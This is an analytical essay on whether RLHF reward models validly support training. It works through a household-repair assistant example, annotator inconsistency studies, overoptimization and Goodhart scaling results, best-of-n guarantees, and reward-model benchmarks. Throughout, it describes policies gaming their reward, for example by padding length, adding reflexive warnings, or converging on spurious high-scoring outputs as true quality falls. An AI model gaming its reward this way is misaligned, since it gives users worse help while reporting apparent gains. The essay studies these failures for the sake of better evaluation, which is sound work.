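Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about household repairs. It has trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons by paid annotators. On held-out comparisons, the reward model picks the answer annotators preferred 78% of the time. The company defines a "better" answer as one that helps someone finish the repair correctly and safely.

The first argument is for the claim "this score tells which of two existing answers is better".

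| Inference | Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Rebuttal that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Annotators choose the answer that they think is better, and the score follows their choices | Annotators make the same choice when they see a pair again, and the reward model predicts choices it has not seen | Annotators often choose at random, or choose the more confident tone |
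| Generalization | Other annotators would rank answers to similar questions in much the same way | A second pool of annotators agrees with the scores on new questions | The rankings reverse with the second pool |
| Extrapolation | The answer that annotators prefer on a screen is the one that works in someone's kitchen | The scores agree with tradespeople's ratings and with trials of the repairs | Answers that read well leave out important steps |
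| Decision | Acting on the ranking does more good than harm | People complete more repairs when the company shows them the higher-scoring answer | The ranking is usually right, but its mistakes are dangerous |

The second argument is for the claim "training this policy to raise this score will make its answers better".

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Rebuttal that would defeat it |
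|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The gaps between scores reflect how much better one answer is, as well as which is better | Gaps grow with tradespeople's ratings of how much a difference matters | A neat layout earns a large gap, and a correct safety step earns a small one |
| Generalization | The score works for every kind of question in training | New annotators agree with the scores on each kind of question | Training includes electrical questions, which the comparisons hardly covered |
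| Extrapolation | The score still tracks quality on the answers that training produces | Tradespeople rate answers from several points in training, and their ratings rise with the score | The score keeps rising after the ratings have stopped |
| Explanation | The score rises because the answers are more useful for repairs | The gain remains when tradespeople compare answers of similar length and style | The policy has learned to write longer answers |
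| Decision | With this method and this amount of training, the benefits outweigh the side effects and no alternative is clearly better | A trial compares the trained policy with the starting policy and with the alternatives, including on tasks that the score doesn't cover | Answers about plumbing improve, but the policy stops telling people when to call an electrician |

The company's 78% figure is evidence for the scoring inference in the first table. If the held-back comparisons include new questions, it also supports part of the generalization inference. It provides almost no evidence about the last three rows of the second table. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

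### What training adds

Before training, the company can check the reward model only on current answers, and a score that ranks those well can still be useless for training. Suppose the company's comparisons came from two systems. The stronger system gets 80% of repairs right and almost always ends with a safety warning. The weaker one gets 50% right and hardly ever adds a warning. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they included a warning would nearly always score the stronger system's answer higher. When exactly one of the two answers is right, it would pick the right one about 80% of the time, because only the stronger system is right in 40% of pairs and only the weaker one is right in 10%.

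Now the company trains the weaker system on this score, and the system learns to add a warning to every answer. Its average score rises to match the stronger system's, but it still gets only 50% of repairs right.

In the comparisons, warnings were a sign of a more careful system, but adding a warning doesn't make a system more careful. Kane noted that astronomers use a star's color as an indicator of its temperature. They can rely on it partly because nobody is trying to change the star's color. The company can rank existing answers by any feature that goes along with quality, but for training it needs features that improve the answer when the policy produces more of them.

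The second argument therefore needs an explanation inference, which the first can mostly do without. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) offers some evidence from real training runs. Its researchers trained reward models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and applied the same RLHF recipe with each. They then tested the policies on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark with an optional adjustment to separate substance from style. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the result depended substantially on whether this adjustment was on, and the training curves showed that the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer lengths stayed much more stable.

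Scores from two reward models can rise for different reasons, and a developer who looked only at the scores could not tell why each rose. Stable length is reassuring about the larger model, but it rules out only the explanation that the policy gained reward by writing longer responses. A policy could also gain reward by sounding more certain without using more words.

The decision inference has to cover harms as well as gains. Kane held that an evaluation of a score's use must include its consequences, and that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable. His approach is broader than Messick's attribution rule, and it helps with the case that Messick's rule handled badly, in which training turns an accurately recorded 60–40 split into 98–2. The developer can reject that use and keep the interpretation, since the score still accurately records what people prefer. The problem is the choice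 of τ, the strength of the training penalty.

In this respect τ resembles the cutoff on the placement test. Kane thought that nobody needed a study to show that calculus requires algebra, but that the choice of cutoff deserved careful scrutiny. The cutoff depends on how scores relate to success in each course, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how many places the courses have, and the test scores alone can't settle these questions. Similarly, the company can't determine from a reward model how far to train its policy, so it needs separate evidence for that.

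### A use precise enough to fail

In another article on his approach, Kane says that interpretations and uses must be well defined to count as valid. "We use the reward model to make the assistant more helpful" is too vague to meet this standard, because if the results are disappointing, the company can always say that the assistant needed more or less training, or that helpfulness meant something else.

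A better statement would commit the company to details like these:

| Part of the use | What the company specifies |
|---|---|
| Prompts | English questions about plumbing, carpentry and appliances, from last year's records; no electrical work |
| Policy | The current version of the assistant |
| Algorithm | Proximal Policy Optimization, with τ at 0.1 |
| KL budget | An average KL divergence from the starting policy of at most 10 per answer |
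| Stopping rule | Stop at 500 updates or at the KL budget, whichever comes first, and test that version |
| Predicted gain | On 500 new questions, tradespeople who don't know which policy wrote which answer prefer the trained policy's at least 60% of the time |
| Limit on harm | No more than 1 answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous instruction |

The predicted gain could easily fail to appear. If the tradespeople had no preference, they would almost never choose the trained policy's answer 300 times out of 500, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence that they prefer it. If they chose it 52% of the time, the argument would have failed, however much the reward score had risen. The company could then try a different τ or a narrower set of questions, but that would be a new use of the score and would need a new test.

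The limit on harm is harder to check. Even if the tradespeople found no dangerous instructions in 500 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 1,000. The company would need about 3,000 answers with no dangerous instructions to be reasonably confident of meeting its limit. A test large enough to show an average improvement may therefore be much too small to show that a harm is rare enough.

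The statement should include the amount of training because evidence for one amount may not apply to another. A trial at a KL divergence of 10 supports training up to about that point, but it gives the company little reason to expect the same benefits at 50. The statement should also name the training method, since best-of-n can choose only among answers the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can make previously rare answers common.

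*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) set numerical criteria for its hypotheses before the training runs. One criterion was that the rank correlation between the spread of rewards and the change in answer length should be at most 0.5 at step 200. The paper also scored every answer from training and evaluation with two "gold" models, whose scores were never part of the reward. The training runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while all the scoring, sampling and reward-model training together took under 100, so limited computing power is a poor reason to skip such checks. However, a gold model may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

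### Do annotators' choices record preferences?

Kane advised testing the weakest assumptions, but he also noted that some inferences are more basic than others. If the algebra test doesn't measure algebra, no conclusion that depends on its scores is reliable. For a reward model, the scoring inference is the basic one, because both arguments assume that annotators had a preference and that their responses recorded it.

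*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption without using Kane's framework. It draws on older survey research. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were hardly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories. A non-attitude is a response from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot, and it may change with the wording or with whatever comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions. A genuine preference should be reasonably stable.

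They propose four checks to tell these apart. A developer can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it, change the order of presentation, or compare the annotator's responses to related items. Few datasets allow these checks, since annotators rarely see the same item twice. The researchers used two datasets that allow some of them. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100.

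PRISM reports 683 cases in which one annotator rated two very similar items. In 136 of these cases (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting ratings in 56% of their own cases, which is compatible with the lower overall figure if a few consistent annotators supplied many of the cases.

They then examined 44 conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. But they selected these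 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't conclude that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes.

Of seven pairs of similar prompts examined in PluriHarms, three were judged equivalent in meaning. Within those three pairs, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Three pairs are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the reactor ratings are hard to explain as a considered judgment.

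In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. When the researchers filtered out annotators with high inconsistency, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who combines ratings by majority vote could therefore change many training labels by choosing whose ratings to keep.

The researchers also say that filtering moved the average rating by about 13 points. But in their detailed analysis, 13.2 points is the difference in average rating between the more consistent and less consistent annotators. If the two groups contributed equally, dropping one would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

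A close vote can flip whenever there are fewer voters, so the 18.6% figure should be compared with the flips that result from dropping the same number of annotators at random. The filtered verdicts also may not be more accurate. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for people who find everything harmful. The figure still shows that the labels depend on a choice that most developers probably never make explicitly.

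Random responses affect the two arguments differently. Suppose people with a real preference choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, but one annotator in five has no preference and chooses at random. The overall share choosing A falls to 74%, and the gap in scores falls from about 1.4 to 1.0. The ranking is still right, so the first argument still holds. But training on this pair becomes weaker, and if random responses are more common for some kinds of questions than others, the size of this effect varies by kind.

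Biased responses are more serious. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the annotators without a preference choose the longer answer, A, 80% of the time because it seems to have taken more work. Overall, annotators then choose A 56% of the time, which would hardly show up in a test of ranking accuracy. But the gap in scores is about 0.24, so with τ at 0.1, a policy that was initially equally likely to write either answer would write the longer one 92% of the time.

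There are good reasons not to dismiss annotations altogether. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, reflect stable preferences. Most reward models learn from such comparisons, whereas these experiments used ratings on a scale. Someone who can't decide whether to rate a greeting 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model. In the abstract on the conference's website, they say more cautiously that their framework raises the question of whether current practice treats noise as signal.

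The repair company could start with a small check, showing annotators 500 of its 50,000 pairs a second time with the order of the answers reversed. This would add only 1% to the number of comparisons, and the company could see how often annotators change their minds and for which kinds of questions.

Repetition would not reveal every problem, though. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean reassuring, each could give the same responses every time, and the reward model would still learn a mixture of two constructs. To detect this, the company would have to compare response patterns across groups of annotators or ask annotators why they chose as they did.

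## How much optimization can evidence gathered before training support?

Suppose all these checks pass for the repair company. Its annotators are consistent, tradespeople agree with them, and the reward model ranks the assistant's current answers well. The company still has to choose a value of τ, or of n if it uses best-of-n, and a stronger setting moves the assistant's answers further from the ones the company has checked.

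The usual warning is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "overoptimization" to mean training so hard against a reward model that true quality starts to fall. Developers need a rough estimate of how far training can go before this happens, and Goodhart's law doesn't provide one.

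### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A policy answers a prompt with one of three outputs. The reward score is 60% true quality and 40% spurious score, which stands for anything the preference data reward but users don't need.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious score | Reward score |
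|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, this reward score looks good. Its correlation with quality is 0.88. It correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the policy, because it is wrong only about C, which hardly ever appears.

Gans applies the usual reweighting by e^(r/τ) and shows that as τ approaches zero, the policy ends up writing C every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The same formula gives the steps in between:

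| τ | Share of C | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Moderate training improves quality a good deal, because it replaces B with A much faster than it brings in C. Quality is highest when τ is about 0.035 and falls below its starting level when τ is less than about 0.008. Between the last two rows, mean reward rises by 0.012 while mean quality falls by almost 0.3, so someone watching only the reward would see a slight improvement.

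Two reward models can look similar on the evidence gathered before training and still have opposite effects on the policy. If the spurious scores of A and B in the example were both zero, the three rewards would be 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The order of the outputs would be the same, so ranking accuracy would still be 92%, and the correlation with quality would be 0.82 instead of 0.88. But with τ at 0.02, mean quality after training would be 0.471 instead of 0.850, so the changed reward model makes the policy worse at a setting where the original improves it. The difference comes from how far C's score exceeds A's, and to see it a developer would have to examine an output that turns up once in fifty draws.

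Best-of-n gives the same results with both reward models because they rank the outputs in the same order. Mean quality rises to 0.844 at n = 4, then falls to 0.537 at n = 64. Gans argues that developers who expect their objectives to change should keep a general policy and select among its outputs later, since they can then replace the scorer without retraining. In this example, that advantage would not protect them from a flaw in the scorer they are using.

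### Noise, missing data and extreme errors

True quality can fall behind the score for several reasons, and they have different implications for how far training can go.

The mildest is regression to the mean. Students with the highest marks on one exam tend to do a little worse on the next, since some of them were lucky the first time. Similarly, if a reward score is true quality plus independent random error, the highest-scoring answers are partly answers with lucky errors. When quality and error both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

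var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

If errors are half as spread out as quality, this fraction is 1 / 1.25, or 80%, so a 2-point gain in the score brings a 1.6-point gain in quality. If errors of this kind produced a correlation of 0.88, about 77% of every score gain would carry over to quality, however long training went on. The same correlation is therefore compatible with both steady improvement and the collapse in Gans's example.

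Reversals can happen when training moves the policy toward answers that the comparisons hardly covered. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers and keeps rewarding extra words after they stop helping. They think failures outside the training data caused most of the decline in quality in their experiments, but they did not test this separately.

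Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if a policy's reward scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, some other policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. A KL penalty therefore can't rule out a huge score with no improvement in quality.

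For example, suppose the chance that a score's error exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average error is then 1.5, and one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a policy instead writes such an answer once in a thousand times, its average score rises by about 1.5 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.013. If it instead writes one answer in a million with an error above a million, the gain is again about 1.5 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. In both cases, nearly all of its answers are the same as before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 1.5 points from errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 1.1.

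The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores mostly looked close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for strings with unusually high scores, the best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average. It was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would gain 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the main problem with reward models like these two, though both were small and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

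A developer worried about extreme errors can cap the score. Another option, from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), is to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of rare outputs with extreme scores. The paper proves that, for a broad class of tails, the average score then can't grow without limit at a fixed divergence. Quality can still collapse without extreme scores, as it does in Gans's example, where every score lies between 0.48 and 0.64.

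Kwa and colleagues also show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. They suspect that real errors are not independent of quality, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Strict selection on this score picks middling answers with lucky errors. They state that expected quality returns to its starting average in the limit, but working through their numbers gives a limit one standard deviation above that average, because selection still favors the best of the middling answers. Either way, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.

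### Gao's experiment and its successors

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score.

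The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the gains in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, with the gain reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

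The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results from mild optimization, with n up to 1,000. They then tested it on much stronger optimization, with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well. The curve's coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. But the prediction relied on gold scores for answers that optimization had already selected. A developer who has scored only the starting policy's answers can't estimate β, so they can't locate the peak.

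KL divergence was also a poor scale for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain. If the repair company had evidence that best-of-n was safe up to a KL divergence of 10, it could not assume that the same limit applied to reinforcement learning. Adding an explicit KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

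The largest limitation is the gold model. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a gold model trained on their choices will probably score the wrong answer higher, and the experiment will treat that score as true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this source of overoptimization. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems. Policies today are far more capable than the 1.2-billion-parameter one they mostly used, so the specific numbers are mainly of historical interest.

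The general pattern has held up in later work, and evidently doesn't depend on having an explicit reward score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

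### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt.

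The formula combines two upper bounds on how much training can raise average quality, both of which assume that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The first is σ√(2K), for a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the developer has learned nothing about any others. Training can at most find the best of those 2pM, which is on average no more than σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

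Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more training only risks overoptimization. The repair company has 50,000 comparisons. If every response suited every prompt, log(pM) would be 10.8, and the company's planned KL budget of 10 would be about right. If only 1% did, log(pM) would be 6.2, and the budget would be too large. The company has no obvious way to measure p, so this is a rough guide at best. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise log(pM) by only 0.7.

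To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. These peak gains grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation across all their tests. M and √M fitted much worse. But for the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact form of the rule is less certain than the finding that returns diminish.

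The researchers needed the gold scores to find the best n, and a developer with only a reward model doesn't have them. They also reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, and list human preferences and policy training as future work. The theory also assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, which makes them useful but also makes them fail in systematic ways. The formula is best read as a limit on how much optimization M comparisons could justify under favorable conditions, and a developer who stays below it may still overoptimize.

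### A guarantee for best-of-n

Elementary probability gives a firmer guarantee for best-of-n. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's probability in a single draw. Selection therefore can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was before.

Let ε be the average size of the gap between score and true quality, measured on the starting policy's answers. After selection, the average gap is at most nε. The average score before selection may also be wrong by up to ε, so

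true gain ≥ score gain − (n + 1)ε

Suppose scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.02. At n = 4 the developer subtracts 0.10 from the score gain. At n = 64 the deduction is 1.30, which is more than the whole scale, so the guarantee is empty. If the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the numbers are:

| n | Expected score gain | Deduction | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
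| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 22 | 0.46 | 0.46 | None |
| 64 | 0.48 | 1.30 | None |

The true gain may well be larger than the table guarantees, because the formula allows for all the error falling on the answers that selection favors. But errors can fall that way. Suppose 2% of answers are worthless and get a perfect score of 1, while the score is exactly right for all the others. The average error is again 0.02. Best-of-4 raises average quality from 0.49 to 0.74, but best-of-64 lowers it to 0.27, because 73% of the batches contain a worthless answer, which is then always selected.

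The guarantee depends on an estimate of ε, and ranking accuracy doesn't provide one. The repair company would have to ask tradespeople to rate a random sample of the assistant's answers on the same scale as the score. It would also need a larger sample for a larger n. As with dangerous instructions, finding no severe errors in a sample of 500 would still be consistent with a rate of up to 6 per 1,000 answers. At that rate, answers with severe errors could make up at most about 2% of what users receive when n is 4, but nearly a third when n is 64.

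Reinforcement learning is much harder to cover in this way. With scores from 0 to 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective can make an answer up to e^(1/τ) times as common as before. When τ is 1, that is a factor of 2.7, so the guarantee works about as well as it does for best-of-3. When τ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee is useless unless the average error is tiny. Even this limit may not hold, because training may not reach the policy that maximizes the objective. A KL budget doesn't solve the problem either, because a policy within a budget of 10 could write nothing except answers that used to appear once in 22,000 times.

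Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for reinforcement learning in general. A low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions of data under which a policy can do well on the learned reward and still have high regret, and penalties like KL divergence don't remove this problem. The case with 2% worthless answers shows how this can happen, since an average gives little information about where the errors are.

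In another theoretical result, by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), coverage matters as much as average error. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, a policy can fail even when the reward model it is trained on, fitted to comparisons in the ordinary way, converges on the true reward. A pessimistic version, which gives answers lower scores where the data make the reward less certain, succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough. For the repair company, this would mean giving lower scores to answers unlike those in its comparisons, and so missing some unusual answers that are good.

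### Do imperfect targets have to fail?

Some people make the stronger claim that optimizing any incomplete measure must eventually do harm. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* examines an influential argument for this claim by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In their model, the state of the world has several good features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the measure leaves at least one feature out. They prove that if optimization reaches the highest possible value of the measure, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level, because resources spent on an omitted feature could always have raised the measure instead.

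This doesn't yet show that the result is bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a mathematical condition called compactness, which Neth argues is both too weak and too strong. He gives an example with two features, x and y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, and resources limit the two so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Optimizing x alone leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if both features started at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't establish that optimization makes things worse than they were. It also excludes any true value with a lower limit, but Neth points out that optimization can still do harm when there is such a limit.

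He replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and losing that feature entirely would leave things worse than they are today, no matter what else improved. Under this condition, optimizing the measure to its maximum eventually does harm. The condition seems plausible for repair advice, because if the score left out safety, no improvement in clarity would make up for an assistant that ignored safety entirely.

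Neth's remaining claim is about the long run. He accepts that a measure can be "locally valid", meaning that raising it also raises true value near the starting point, and his results don't show how far that region extends. Best-of-4 sampling or a KL penalty with a large τ stops well short of the maximum. Ordinary training also may not force the trade-offs in his model, since a mediocre answer can often become both clearer and safer. His argument concerns measures that omit a feature completely, whereas a reward model that takes the whole answer as input may respond to safety weakly or inconsistently. The philosophical argument therefore gives a developer good reason not to optimize without limit, but little reason to reject a modest and specific amount of training.

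Neth also distinguishes doing worse than today from doing worse than one could have done. In his example, someone who starts with both features at 2 gains 0.25 by optimizing x alone, but would have gained about 2.6 by optimizing both. A company in this position could truthfully report that training improved its assistant, even though it might have done much better by paying for a score that covered safety.

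## Do tests of reward models predict how training on them turns out?

Developers can check whether a test of reward models predicts training outcomes by testing several reward models, training a policy on each, and seeing whether the reward models that did better on the test produced better policies. If they reliably did, a developer could pick a reward model by its test result without knowing exactly how training goes wrong.

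Researchers call a test of this kind a reward model benchmark. It gives a score to a reward model instead of an answer.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks consist of prompts with several answers each, one of which is known to be the best. The reward model scores the answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the best answer gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real users' chats and had not appeared in other evaluations. The prompts cover factual accuracy, math, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of answers.

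A sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. The size of the gaps between scores matters in reinforcement learning, but Ties is the only domain that tests it, and Ties makes up one-sixth of the total.

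Malik and colleagues chose tasks on which an answer is objectively better or worse, to avoid rewarding one group's tastes. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that a reward model detects errors, and much weaker evidence that it judges tone or the right amount of detail well. Gehrmann questions whether a benchmark meant for everyone is of much use, since reward models reflect their own companies' policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests reward models on personal preferences, and claims that its scores correlate better with the results of best-of-n and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) than other benchmarks' scores do.

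### One benchmark and two uses

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against both of these uses. For best-of-n, they took prompts from seven standard tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that had been trained to imitate good answers but had not yet gone through RLHF, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answers. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it selected. However, the researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

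For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with PPO on 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6–42 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |
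| Built on a different model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 66–73 | 49–56 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score corresponded to almost no difference in performance after PPO. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models, which the researchers had trained on data with flipped preferences. One scored 6%, far worse than guessing, and seriously damaged the policy. Another scored 22%, about as well as guessing, and left the policy's performance almost unchanged.

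The mismatched reward models did well on the benchmark but badly in training. The one with the highest benchmark score of all 17 reward models also gave the best result at best-of-16, but PPO on its scores raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Another reward model had the third-worst result at best-of-16 and the fourth-best after PPO. Both experiments used the same policy, so a developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score could get one that works well for best-of-16 but poorly for PPO.

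Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published results, is about 0.72. Without the three bad models it is about −0.72, because the highest scorers that remain are mostly mismatched. How well the benchmark appears to predict PPO results therefore depends almost entirely on which reward models a study includes.

The mismatches do not look drastic. Three of the five reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same Meta model as the Tulu policy. The other two were built on the Tulu model itself but were trained on comparisons that used different prompts from PPO. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The researchers also found that reward models tend to favor text from their own family of models, but did not show that this caused the poor training results. Other benchmarks also predicted PPO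 results poorly.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the reward model itself. In Kane's terms, their evidence supports a decision about best-of-n with a policy like the one they tested, but for PPO it supports little more than rejecting a reward model that does very badly.

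Even these PPO results may be too favorable, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from each reward model's runs. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still score well. The nine matched reward models might also have produced policies that differ in ways the tests don't cover, such as honesty about uncertainty.

An earlier study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies, and the way researchers measured accuracy affected how well it predicted the outcome.

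### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton, offers one explanation. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of answers the policy writes. If those scores are nearly equal, each update changes the policy very little, even if the scores are in the right order.

Suppose the repair company's assistant writes a clear answer about half the time, a muddled one about half the time, and a dangerous one almost never. One reward model gives the clear answer 0.51, the muddled one 0.50 and the dangerous one −1, which is the correct order. Another gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 1. It ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, but its gap between the clear and muddled answers is 80 times as large. In a simple policy that adjusts the odds of each answer separately, the clear answer therefore initially gains on the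 muddled one 80 times as fast. Training on the second reward model improves the assistant faster at first, but if it continues long enough, the assistant learns to give dangerous advice.

Multiplying all the first reward model's scores by 80 would remove the difference in speed. But developers often put scores on a standard scale, and if they set that scale using a wide range of answers, including dangerous ones, the scores of the two common answers will remain close together.

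The quantity that matters here is reward variance, the variance of the scores across the current policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two answers drawn at random. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

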